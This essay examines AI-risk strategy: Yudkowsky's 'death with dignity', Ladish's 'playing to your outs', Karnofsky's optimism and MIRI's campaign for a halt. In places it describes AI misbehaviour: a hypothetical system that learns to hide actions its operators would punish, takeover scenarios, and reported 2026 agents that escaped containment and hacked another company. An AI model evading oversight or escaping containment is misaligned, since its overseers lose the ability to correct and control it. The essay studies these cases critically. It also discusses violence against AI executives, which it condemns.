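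The argument from harm is stronger. Yudkowsky thought desperate schemes were usually destructive because the people who invent them answer every objection with "otherwise we're all doomed", including warnings about side effects. One reader parodied the habit with a plan to start a third world war because it might leave a 2% chance of aligning AI. Yudkowsky gave no list of real schemes and their results, so "usually" is his judgement, but the pattern he described is easy to recognise. His argument also provides a practical test, which is whether a scheme's backers can say what damage it would do if it failed, and why that damage would matter to people who turn out not to be doomed.

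He added that such schemes take money and people away from realistic work. In the 2021 conversation, however, he said that more money for alignment would not obviously help, because it would produce more low-quality research, and that he didn't know what to tell other researchers to try. By his own account, then, losing only money to such a scheme would have done the realistic work little harm at the time, but losing its few exceptional researchers would have done much more.

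A campaign for a halt can pass these tests even if it will probably fail. Campaigners don't have to assume that governments will agree, and they can prepare for a refusal. The campaign becomes a comfortable improbability if campaigners turn down other useful work because "without a halt we're dead anyway", or if they stop asking what it might damage.

### Ethics at the price of failure

Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to plans that require people to do wrong, such as robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people who consider this will think unprompted about insurance costs, the chance of getting caught, the robbers' reputation and what would happen if everybody did it. Others see only the money and the grateful recipients, and believe the consequences justify the robbery. Yudkowsky told the second group to stop calculating and rely on an ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour.

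Yudkowsky gave people who do calculate well a different reason for restraint, which is that an unethical act gains nothing if the world is going to end anyway. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote, and he therefore considered himself a relatively safe person to be near. He applied the same argument to lying to people to keep up their hopes, and he thought such lies would also destroy trust when it was most needed.

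This case for restraint depends on the unethical plan failing. Yudkowsky admitted that there might be something to argue about if breaking one's ethics would save the world, and he told readers not to treat his words as a promise to play nice. Telling someone who thinks a robbery would pay for a project with a 20% chance of saving everyone that the plan will fail won't stop them, because they don't believe it. The argument is therefore least likely to restrain people who accept Yudkowsky's view of the stakes but are more hopeful than he is. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 50% is on the steep part of the curve, where they expect extra effort to do the most good.

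Yudkowsky's remark about film villains works better for these people. A villain explains a grand scheme that breaks every rule for some enormous benefit, and the audience can see that it won't work. Yudkowsky thought a desperate person who found a promising but unethical plan had probably just lowered their standards until something passed. This is a reason to distrust the 20% estimate itself. It also applies when a plan looks good, which is when people are tempted and need the warning.

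Yudkowsky's argument still leaves each person to judge whether they are the exception. He acknowledged that some of his admirers did not seem safe in the way he claimed to be, and said he had failed to teach them what he knew. He still spoke plainly about doom, even though it might drive some people to desperation, because years of trying not to cause panic hadn't helped. An organisation that attracts frightened supporters would be wiser to adopt flat rules against crime and violence than to expect every supporter to derive them from an estimate of the odds.

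### Was it a joke?

Yudkowsky chose the date deliberately. Near the end of the post, an imagined questioner asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" he replies, then adds that it is a preview of what he might have to say later if matters became that desperate. The questioner is relieved. Yudkowsky says that only the questioner can decide which mental world to live in, and should do so by working out what is true. When the questioner still wants somebody else to decide, he mentions that many serious people think general AI is thirty years away. He says he expects people who find that persuasive to be happier and less disruptive if they go on believing it.

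Yudkowsky wanted to leave an easy way out for anyone who might react badly, but doing so made his meaning less clear in a post that urged people to speak plainly. One reader complained that it took a long time to decide whether these were Yudkowsky's real thoughts or ones he expected to have in some future emergency.

The September 2021 conversation shows that he meant it. When a participant asked how he would direct other people's research, he said he didn't know and saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could only prepare for some miracle they couldn't foresee, and that the way to do that was probably "to die with more dignity on the mainline".

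Yudkowsky used the idea of dignity again in other conversations that MIRI published in the following months, to grade how an AI company might behave. Suppose an early system learns to avoid actions that its operators would notice and punish. He expected the operators to be pleased that it behaved so well. If they had what he called an unrealistic amount of dignity, they would recognise a warning sign, stop, and try to align the system, but they would fail and somebody else would go ahead. He put companies lower on the scale if they saw a system misbehave in a final test and carried on anyway, and lower still if they never thought to hold such a test.

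### Does dignity motivate people?

A reader called AI_WAIFU wrote that whatever the odds, making dignity the goal was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU expected to fight much less hard for dignity than for a future worth living in, and didn't want to look back, if humanity survived, on having settled for the lesser goal. Another reader suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post, on the grounds that the forecast would be just as accurate and the word would encourage people more.

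Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, took this as a disagreement about psychology, since AI_WAIFU had not disputed the odds. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing touch with reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and that people vary enough for each to be right about some of them. He advised people to try different attitudes and keep the ones that worked, and said he wouldn't recommend the dignity framing to everyone doing this kind of work. That is sensible advice for individuals, but an organisation can't tailor its public language to each reader, so if it talks about dying with dignity, it will also reach people who respond by giving up.

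*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* makes a short case for changing the goal. It lists three ways people can keep going when nothing they can do is likely to succeed. They can change their psychology so that long odds no longer stop them, persuade themselves that success is likely, or change their goal to one they can reach. Changing their psychology would be ideal but is very hard. If they adopt a false belief, they will draw other conclusions from it and soon make bad predictions about AI and bad decisions. A substitute goal may also lead them astray, but it doesn't distort their beliefs about the world.

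In a reply to the post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed, but denied that he therefore had to feel defeated. He thought he could keep looking for plans that would save humanity, which most people find too hard under those conditions. He compared the situation to having a mother starving inside a locked vault, and argued that you should look for plans that get her out even if you know you probably can't open the door in time. Turner thought this search would also turn up better "dignified" plans than a search for dignity would.

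Turner feared that dignity points would let people feel satisfied with merely having tried. He cited an older essay by Yudkowsky, which warned against "trying to try". Somebody who only wants to have tried to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket and feel satisfied. Turner's fear is reasonable because nobody can observe how much an action changes humanity's odds of survival. One writer who found peace in working without hope compared it to video games in which the enemy always wins eventually and people play hard to last longer than before. Those players can see how long they lasted, but a researcher who has published a paper can't tell whether it earned humanity any dignity, and can easily assume that it did.

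Turner also complained that Yudkowsky had little advice for people who wanted to start working on alignment. Turner would have told them that the situation was bleak but that they should learn about deep learning anyway, because a breakthrough would be wasted if too few people could develop it. He wanted researchers to list the possible lucky breaks by probability, work out what each would require, and train people accordingly. Yudkowsky could have accepted nearly all of this as a way to earn dignity, so their practical disagreement is small and concerns which attitude leads people to do the work. A commenter on Turner's reply warned of the opposite failure, in which someone is so determined to win that they forget how little of the situation they can see.

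Readers reacted to the post in opposite ways. One wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, since they could no longer leave it to the experts, and set aside four days to see whether they could make progress. Another said they were going drinking. A third had cried over the post and guessed that despair might seriously hurt between 10% and 40% of AI safety researchers. These readers chose to comment and nobody followed up with them, so their comments show that both reactions occur but not which is more common.

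The distress of expecting catastrophe can last for years. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), a parent who already expected to lose everything they valued describes how this felt worse after they had a daughter. They could not promise her that she would reach adolescence. A forecast can cause such distress whatever anyone says about dignity, but an organisation that spreads the forecast has some responsibility for helping people live with it.

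Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who thought Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong, objected to the post's influence. He explained in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that he decided to write publicly because he thought the belief that everyone was virtually certain to die soon would be very damaging if the community adopted it. He thought the post's impact came largely from people's habit of deferring to Yudkowsky, since it contained little argument for that belief. The post does take the forecast as given, though Yudkowsky published arguments for it later. But people who accept the forecast on trust can't easily tell when new evidence should change it, and they may despair for longer than the facts justify.

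Pessimism can also help to bring about what it predicts. In a preface to the September 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky passed on a warning from the researcher Andrew Critch that if people think AI companies can't coordinate, they won't try to make it happen. In response, Yudkowsky added that some leading figures at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. He explained that his pessimism was about what would happen after the technology had spread further.

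### What Yudkowsky has said since

Yudkowsky kept the idea after 2022. In early 2023 the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, read him a line they attributed to a MIRI executive, that the institute had given up hope but not the fight. According to *Transcript*, he replied, "what else is there to do?", and said that people without good ideas should pursue their mediocre ones until the world ends. He said that if OpenAI stopped seeking publicity, kept its research secret and looked for systems that were easier to align, it would still fail, but would have "died with more dignity". He said the only hope he was still pursuing was an unforeseen solution, and compared it to hoping that a patient with stage four cancer will suddenly recover.

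In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (late 2025), Yudkowsky described how he copes. He finds the character driven mad by approaching doom a cliché, and considers it "beneath my dignity" to become one. He remembers that the end of the world is not about him, and he has simply decided to stay sane. He did not expect these methods to work for many other people and told readers to find their own, which is close to Bensinger's advice in 2022. One reader replied that people whose sense of purpose depended on leaving a mark on the world wouldn't know what a sane response was. They need to know what to do as well as what to avoid.

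The dignity argument doesn't tell a group which policy to demand. In the September 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky doubted that public fear of AI would achieve much. He said it might gain a few months or a couple of years, but he couldn't see what anyone would do with the time. He also worried that officials would use the fear as a reason to build general AI first. A participant guessed that a lack of public support had slowed research on the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the opposition had also driven the science abroad and ruled out even its good uses, because nobody could steer the opposition.

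After the 2022 post, a reader argued that if alignment had no chance, a serious attempt at policy was an enormous neglected opportunity, and put the chance that such an attempt would succeed above 50%. A sceptic told the reader to start with a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, which should be easier. A year later, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for a worldwide moratorium. In an interview soon afterwards, he said he had assumed the idea had no popular support. He thought he might have been wrong, because he had heard that ordinary people were more open to it than the people he usually talked to. It seemed foolish and undignified to him not even to try to say what should be done.

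## Playing to your outs: Ladish's alternative and its problems

Within about a week of the "death with dignity" post, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish proposed a different way to think about the same forecast, taken from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Ladish had been discussing the post with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix, and Rose pointed out that good Magic players who are losing badly look for their outs, the unlikely but possible developments that would still let them win. They then play for one of those instead of trying to limit the damage. Ladish thought people who expect an AI catastrophe should do the same.

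### A losing hand

*Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), published by the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, describes a professional match in which Craig Jones was losing to Olivier Ruel. Jones drew Char, a spell that can damage either a creature or a player. One commentator wanted him to kill Ruel's best creature, which would have kept Jones in the game for a few more turns but left him losing. Jones instead aimed the spell at Ruel, leaving him with three life points. Jones then drew Lightning Helix, which deals three damage, and won. If he had drawn the wrong card, he would have lost sooner than if he had killed the creature.

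The publisher also gives a simpler example, in which a player can win only by drawing End Hostilities, a card that destroys every creature on the table. A player who assumes the card will come keeps one creature in hand, where it can't be destroyed, and sacrifices another to block an attack. Suppose four of the 40 cards left to draw are copies of End Hostilities, so the chance of drawing one next turn is 10%. These numbers and the others below are invented.

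| Way of playing | Chance of winning with the card | Chance of winning without it | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good play | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| As if the card will come | 60% | 0% | 6% |

The probability of drawing the card doesn't affect the choice. With one copy left instead of four, the overall chances of winning fall to 0.5% and 1.5%, but playing to the out is still three times as likely to win. The player loses without the card, so assuming it will come makes the loss happen a few turns sooner at most.

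Some positions have no outs. In *Winning Games You've Lost*, the tournament player Emma Handy imagines a deck that contains only lands and copies of Lava Spike, a spell that deals three damage. The opponent has eight life points and will win in two turns. The player needs three more Lava Spikes but has time to draw only two, so Handy advises conceding. In less clear positions, she first checks whether the best possible series of draws would win. If it would, she works out how to survive long enough to draw those cards, and then how the opponent will try to stop her.

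### Is it the same strategy?

Ladish wrote that his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. Both men want people to improve the odds of survival, face how poor those odds are, and be ready if an opportunity comes. But "dying with dignity" made Ladish think of a terminally ill patient at peace with death, whereas he pictured a Magic player with a losing hand as alert and still trying to win. He also disagreed with Yudkowsky's advice not to set one's heart on survival. Hope helped him get up in the morning, and he thought he could keep it while admitting he would probably lose.

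Ladish was sure that the dignity framing was bad for him, but much less sure that his own would suit other people. One reader suggested using both, with people first going through something like mourning so that they stopped deceiving themselves, and then thinking about outs in their daily work. Another preferred dignity because people who had come to terms with death early might be less likely to panic when dangerous AI was close, which is when a lucky break would be most useful.

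The two framings could also lead people to do different work. A reader compared the dignity approach to tidying a program when you don't know where the bugs are. You can often tell which of two plans is more careful, even if both seem to have no chance of success. Someone looking for outs wants to see a route to victory first. Ladish's replies make this difference smaller, because he admitted he didn't know of any outs. He was working on things an out might require and hoping somebody would find one. In his post, he recommends spending most of your time on that search, for example by looking for new alignment methods, exceptional researchers, or policies that would slow the race between AI companies. Until somebody finds an out, this is hard to distinguish from what Yudkowsky recommended.

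### Assumptions that every plan needs

Yudkowsky had warned against comfortable improbabilities, and the card player in the example seems to rely on one. They act as if they will draw a card that has only a 10% chance of coming.

But the player doesn't believe the card will come, and would still bet against it. They use the assumption only to choose a move, which is safe because they lose with any other card whatever they do. Few assumptions outside card games are safe in this way. If humanity could survive in several ways, a plan that relies on one of them might damage the others, so it matters how likely each one is.

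Ladish distinguished comfortable improbabilities from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". He expected any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thought people could reasonably work on one of them even if the others would probably fail. Suppose survival requires three independent successes, each with a 10% chance. Someone who raises one of those chances to 20% doubles the chance of survival, from 0.1% to 0.2%. If either of the other two fails, the work achieves nothing, but no other plan would have succeeded either.

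A group can apply this distinction by asking whether humanity could still survive if the assumption were false. If so, the group needs to know what its plan would do in that case. Whether it answers yes depends on how many routes to survival it can think of, and people easily persuade themselves that their own project is indispensable.

A researcher's favourite alignment method might work only if AI systems happen to represent human intentions in a simple form. Humanity could survive even if they don't, because another method might work or governments might stop anyone from building the dangerous system. The researcher can reasonably pursue the method as one bet among several. The bet becomes a comfortable improbability if the researcher stops considering alternatives or tells an AI company that the problem is solved. Research on ways to check whether a system is aligned is closer to what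 Ladish had in mind, because nearly every technical solution would need such a check.

An international treaty is harder to classify, because people with different forecasts will disagree about whether humanity needs one. If MIRI is right that every course short of a halt leaves an unacceptable risk, nearly every route to survival includes a halt, and it makes sense to work for one even at very poor odds. Someone who thinks alignment may be fairly easy would see a treaty as one out among several and would want to know how campaigning for it affects the others. A treaty is also more like a blocking creature than a winning card. It would give humanity more time, but people would still have to solve alignment or, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, make themselves smarter first. Any treaty would need ways to check that countries comply, and people can develop those before governments show any interest.

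One of Ladish's readers suggested a third kind of out, a disaster caused by a weaker AI system shortly before anyone builds general AI. The headlines might give governments a slim chance to restrict research. Of the three outs, this is the most like drawing a card, since campaigners can't control whether it happens. Drafting laws in advance wastes little effort if the disaster never comes. But humanity could survive without a disaster, so a group that put off its other work to wait for one would be relying on a comfortable improbability. The disaster might also fail to bring the restrictions the group hoped for. Yudkowsky had warned that people don't suddenly start making careful decisions when they are frightened. And a group whose plans depend on a disaster may come to welcome one, or do less to prevent it.

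### What a card player knows

Joe Collman, who commented on Ladish's post, thought the analogy's greatest weakness was that Magic players know which cards are in their deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs people have thought of may be a small share of the total.

People who play only to the outs they can see may therefore destroy other outs without noticing. Suppose a group knows of one route to survival with a 1% chance, and the routes it hasn't thought of add another 3%. An aggressive plan doubles the chance of the known route and halves the chance of the rest. The group thinks it has doubled humanity's chances, but the total has fallen from 4% to 3.5%. Collman's example was buying time. He could easily imagine bad plans to delay AI that would do great harm elsewhere but look rational to someone who assumed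 there was no other way to survive. People usually make that assumption without stating it, by failing to ask what somebody else might come up with.

Another commenter thought that, if Yudkowsky was right, the main problem was that humanity had no outs and people mistook their plans for outs. Ladish agreed that this was a real problem, but he worried that Yudkowsky's framing would discourage people from trying to come up with good plans. A leading alignment researcher had told him that hearing that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. A group can take both worries seriously by welcoming speculative proposals but demanding much better evidence before carrying one out, since an idea does little harm until somebody acts on it.

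Another reader pointed out that things may be less bad than they look. Suppose the opponent in the card game sometimes blunders, so that ordinary play wins 5% of the time even without End Hostilities, but playing as if the card will come gives up that chance. Ordinary play now wins 6.5% of the time overall, against 6% for playing to the out, so a small chance that the player is too pessimistic reverses the advice. Pessimists about AI are in a similar position if they give even a small chance to a more hopeful forecast. The reader thought people should drop the framing, because "find out what your outs are" amounts to learning more about the game.

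Card players also get to practise. According to *Our work is low skill expression*, a strong poker professional's edge over a merely competent player is about 5% of the money wagered, and luck outweighs that edge over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands. People trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have only one game and no reliable way to tell whether they are playing well. The essay therefore recommends a varied set of bets, including some that seem second-best. This offers some protection against unknown outs, but only if the bets don't undermine one another. One of Ladish's readers imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership and expected them to work at cross-purposes. For example, one person's attempt to shut down an AI company may make it harder for another to persuade that company to cooperate.

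### Does the idea encourage recklessness?

In many games, any win is better than any loss, so a player should accept any sacrifice for a slightly better chance of winning. A reader objected that this isn't true of life. A drastic action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chance of survival by 2%, but perhaps not if it improved it by 0.02%. Someone who thinks only about winning may not consider how large the improvement is.

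Ladish had anticipated a more alarming worry, that people would do crazy or violent things. He answered that most such plans are stupid and unlikely to work, for the reasons Yudkowsky had given against desperate schemes, and that playing to your outs was no excuse for carrying out bad plans. The reader thought this missed the point. If every plan has a tiny chance of success, the best one available might still be violent, even if most violent plans are bad. Another reader pointed out that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a few people who took the idea the wrong way could outweigh many who benefited from it. Ladish accepted the concern but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo. The example is not very reassuring, because members of that Japanese cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the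 Tokyo underground in 1995.

Handy's first check, whether a plan would win even if everything went right, gives a better answer. Yudkowsky expects that if one AI company held back, another would build the dangerous system soon afterwards. On that view, an attack on a company or its staff would leave the danger in place even if it did everything the attacker intended. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026, Yudkowsky argued that terrorism is worse than nonviolence at achieving political goals. A commenter replied that the research on this question may be biased, because few academics would want to publish evidence that violent protest works. The case against violence shouldn't rest only on whether it works. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral, so people stress the less obvious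 point that it won't work.

The worry became more pressing on 10 April 2026, when police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and threatening to burn down the company's headquarters. Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026) reported that the suspect had recently written that he feared AI would lead to human extinction. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). His lawyer and parents said he had been in a severe mental health crisis, according to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*.

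Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told reporters that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, said the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he wrote in one message that it was "time to actually act", and that a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban.

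PauseAI argued that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to act on them. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, argued that irresponsible criticism of AI has real-world consequences. We can't tell from a single case which effect is larger, or whether talk of outs is more dangerous than talk of dignity. In 2022, Ladish had been frustrated that readers expected him to add a warning. He compared it to telling people to stand up to bullies and having to add that they shouldn't murder anyone. Since an explicit warning takes almost no effort, a group that tells frightened people to look for outs should include one.

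### Karnofsky and success by luck

Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was losing badly. Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *Success without dignity*, thought the outcome was more open. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the groups working on the problem stopped growing, gained no more influence and had no surprising insights. He still didn't want anyone to relax, because he thought humanity was at a point where extra effort would most improve its chances.

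Karnofsky described how luck might be enough. The first AI systems with roughly human abilities might be easy to align, because they learn human concepts from vast amounts of text and might need only a little further training to act on them as intended. Companies could add simple precautions, such as training some AIs to look for dangers in others. Safe systems would then outnumber dangerous ones and could help people improve computer security, do alignment research or convince governments of the danger. One reason for his optimism has since weakened. The most capable models of early 2023 had received very little reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, but companies now use more of it, as he guessed they would.

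He considered three objections. AI might improve so quickly that nobody gets to use human-level systems for safety work, capable systems might develop dangerous goals by default, or a few dangerous systems might cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumbered them. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right, but together they could still justify a lot of pessimism. If each had a 40% chance of being right, they were independent, and any one would be fatal, humanity would have about a 22% chance of escaping all three.

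Karnofsky also thought that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" up close. He mentioned the eradication of smallpox and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, and compared society's handling of AI to a bed net with holes, which may still keep somebody from catching malaria. His examples show that messy efforts can succeed, but he picked them from the successes, so they don't show how often. One reader found success by luck far-fetched, because people who introduce powerful technologies have rarely shown much foresight, and a good future would require them to solve enormous problems of coordination. But a good future is a higher standard than Karnofsky's, which was only that humanity avoid a takeover. Humanity could do that and still handle many other things badly.

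His forecast changes what people should work on. He wrote that people who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to conclude that almost nothing matters except buying time and supporting brilliant people with unexpected ideas. He suspected that this conclusion suited some of them because they disliked public relations and preferred intellectual work. That criticism fits MIRI less well now that it puts communications ahead of research. Karnofsky thought that every bit of alignment research, monitoring and security work would help, as would knowing current AI systems well and having a good reputation with regulators and the public. Someone who sees that many outs has less reason to rely entirely on a halt, and more reason to worry that an extreme demand would damage the reputation that the smaller measures depend on.

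## The case for asking in public for what would be enough

Karnofsky's advice to keep a good reputation with regulators makes sense if smaller measures could save humanity. Someone who thinks they can't has less to lose by alarming people. In May 2024, MIRI's communications manager explained how the institute meant to campaign on that basis. Well-meaning people had advised it to stay within the Overton window and not to waste credibility on sounding weird. MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window rather than shift it, and decided to say exactly what it believed, which was that only a halt would be enough.

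### Why MIRI won't soften the message

Policymakers build coalitions by giving a little in one place to gain a little in another. MIRI fears that they will bargain in the same way over a law intended to keep humanity alive, and reduce it to an ineffective compromise. This is a reasonable fear about any policy that works only above a threshold. A climate law with half the intended cuts still reduces emissions, but a treaty that exempts one large country may leave that country free to build superintelligence.

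Ordinary politics can still produce strong laws. Friends of the Earth launched a campaign for binding British climate targets in May 2005, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. In 2008 Parliament passed the world's first binding national climate law. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by the forum writer lgonza, compares that campaign and seven others with a newer one by ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. But if lawmakers weaken every bill that reaches them, as MIRI fears, they will also weaken the halt MIRI demands, unless something makes them want the full version.

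MIRI thinks policymakers would want strong enough laws if they understood the danger. It wrote that they would pass and enforce such laws "if and only if they come to understand this central truth", which is that misaligned smarter-than-human systems will kill everyone, including the policymakers' own children. The "only if" means that MIRI also expects them not to act without that understanding.

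Leaders might well act without understanding the risk of misalignment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by MIRI's own governance researchers, notes that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, mass unemployment and misuse, so people who don't worry about misalignment might support one. MIRI has a better case on enforcement, because a halt might have to last for decades, and a government that adopted it to protect jobs could drop it when the economy changed.

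The claim that leaders will act once they understand is more doubtful. At a conference PauseAI held at the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with the campaigners but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes, two of PauseAI's leaders, cite her response in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) to explain why good arguments aren't enough. Fournes used to work in finance, where a fund manager who loses money along with everyone else keeps his clients, but one who loses money alone goes broke. A politician who warns about AI before her colleagues do takes a similar risk.

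The heads of AI companies are an even harder case for MIRI. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he now runs OpenAI. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which each company expects its rivals to continue if it stops. Understanding the danger doesn't solve that problem unless people also believe others will stop. A defender of MIRI could reply that anyone who truly understood would find a way to act, but that claim would be untestable, because every leader who did nothing would count as not having understood.

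MIRI also saw that few other groups were asking in public for what would be enough. Many organisations were already building coalitions and making pragmatic requests, and MIRI reported that many of their staff agreed with it in private but gave a watered-down message in public. Outsiders can't check how many staff did this, and some of those organisations may ask for less because they expect less danger. More groups also speak candidly now than in 2024. ControlAI (2026) says that it tells lawmakers about the risk of extinction "without mincing words", and PauseAI demands a pause at street protests. Each additional candid group probably adds less than MIRI did at first.

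MIRI's remaining reason concerns its reputation. It thought that audiences were numb to ordinary political speech and could tell when somebody was manipulating them. It expected some people to discount what it said or stop inviting it for a while, but believed it would remain known for talking straight. Whether a group owes the public this candour is a separate question, but as a tactic it may be too slow, because a reputation for honesty takes years to become useful and MIRI fears that there may not be many left. Listeners may also trust that MIRI means what it says and still reject its forecast, since honest people can be wrong. Partly for this reason, MIRI wants to keep arguing with technical experts, who it thinks are the only people able to hold it to a high standard.

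### Getting ready before the window opens

A campaign that looks hopeless today may be worthwhile if politics can change suddenly. A policy window is a short period, often after a shock, in which a large change in policy becomes possible. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), from interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three streams that usually run separately. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as needing attention. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals and discard most of them. The political stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A window opens when a pressing problem or a political change lets advocates join all three. It closes too soon for them to invent a workable proposal, so they need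 to have one already and to have spent years getting officials and the public used to it, which Kingdon called "softening up".

The economist Milton Friedman made a similar point in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He thought that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He believed the job of people like him was to keep alternatives alive until the politically impossible became inevitable.

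Suppose there is a one in five chance that a window opens in time, and that governments then agree to a halt one time in ten if a plan and its supporters are ready, but one time in a hundred if they are not. With these invented numbers, preparation raises the chance of a halt from 0.2% to 2%, even though it achieves nothing at least four times in five. A long run of failures before a crisis is therefore weak evidence against the strategy. But the example leaves out the difficulty of moving two governments at once. Kingdon studied one national government, whereas a halt needs the United States and China to be willing at the same time. A shock that frightened both governments would help.

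*Preparing for a warning shot* gives another reason to expect policy windows to matter. Governments tend to react to harm rather than prevent it, so rules that look infeasible today may be open to discussion only after an incident. Campaigners could then ask officials to respond to a failure everyone has seen rather than one that might happen.

None of this shows that a group should demand a halt in public now. It could draft a treaty quietly while lobbying for smaller laws. Da Rui and Fournes supply a reason for the public demand, which is that a crisis needs an organised movement as well as a plan, and a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. They think a pause requires five things:

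- a visible public mandate
- agreement among elites
- political will in several major powers
- a technical framework that is ready to use
- the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action

PauseAI works on the public mandate, the international will and the capacity to respond, and mostly leaves the rest to experts and policy organisations.

Movements are slow to build because people usually join through someone they trust. Da Rui and Fournes cite a 1986 study by the sociologist Doug McAdam of Freedom Summer, a dangerous American civil rights campaign. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who took part differed from those who withdrew mainly in having more ties to other participants and more experience of organising. An event can suddenly bring in far more people than a movement's regular members, but PauseAI's leaders think only an existing movement can use the surge.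 They admit that countries reached a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, but think AI is different because companies and governments have much stronger incentives to continue.

A large movement may also end up working for a different goal. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. One commenter passed on a worry that the industry could co-opt the movement and obtain rules that protect the leading companies. PauseAI's main safeguard is a charter that binds its national chapters, with a central organisation that can take away a chapter's right to use the name.

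COVID-19 is a discouraging example for anyone who relies on preparation. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about research that makes viruses more dangerous. The pandemic drew the world's attention to the subject, and nobody could rule out a laboratory accident as the cause, yet governments did not ban the riskiest research worldwide. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses this case and concludes that humanity can benefit from a warning only if it is ready for one. But the idea of a ban was already "lying around", in Friedman's sense. Perhaps the ban lacked organised public support, which would strengthen PauseAI's argument, or perhaps preparation matters less than its advocates hope.

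Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example of preparation working, though not one to admire. American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an excuse to do it, although Iraq was largely unconnected to them. Politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in governments around the world already wanted a ban.

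*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, published by MIRI's governance team in August 2026, examines which disasters might produce such a reaction. The event has to be likely, early enough to act on, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and react by turning against further development. A suitable policy also has to be available, with well-placed advocates. Campaigners have real control only over that last condition. If the other seven were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all seven holding would be about 8%.

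An engineered pandemic would frighten people, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped to cause it. The public might also want more AI, to design vaccines and detect outbreaks. A cyberattack on a pipeline or power grid would be easier to connect with AI, but companies would offer better AI as the defence. The public might also get used to such attacks if they gradually worsened. MIRI's team concluded that there may never be a warning shot that produces the right response, and that people should act now instead of waiting for one.

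A window could also open too late. Yudkowsky and Soares think a rogue superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt that humans could survive and learn from. Any disaster that people survive will then probably come from a weaker system, and officials may decide that the lesson is to stop terrorists from using AI, or to make AI clever enough to refuse them. This is a serious problem for the readiness argument. A group that can't win a halt today and doubts that a useful window will come has poor odds either way, so it has to argue that its other options are worse.

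Campaigners thought they saw an opening in September 2026. OpenAI agents had escaped containment over the summer and hacked another company, and an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, had then resigned with a warning about extinction. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, called the outcry "a prime opportunity" to start working towards an international prohibition. ControlAI had already shared a draft bill with congressional offices. But the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for "pacing" AI development, which Miotti thought would do nothing about the threat of extinction. MIRI's team had warned the month before that the policies adopted after a crisis are often those that are ready and seem easy. A bill to ban superintelligence also reached Congress that month, but it was unlikely to pass, according to the Associated Press'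 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

### A treaty drafted in advance

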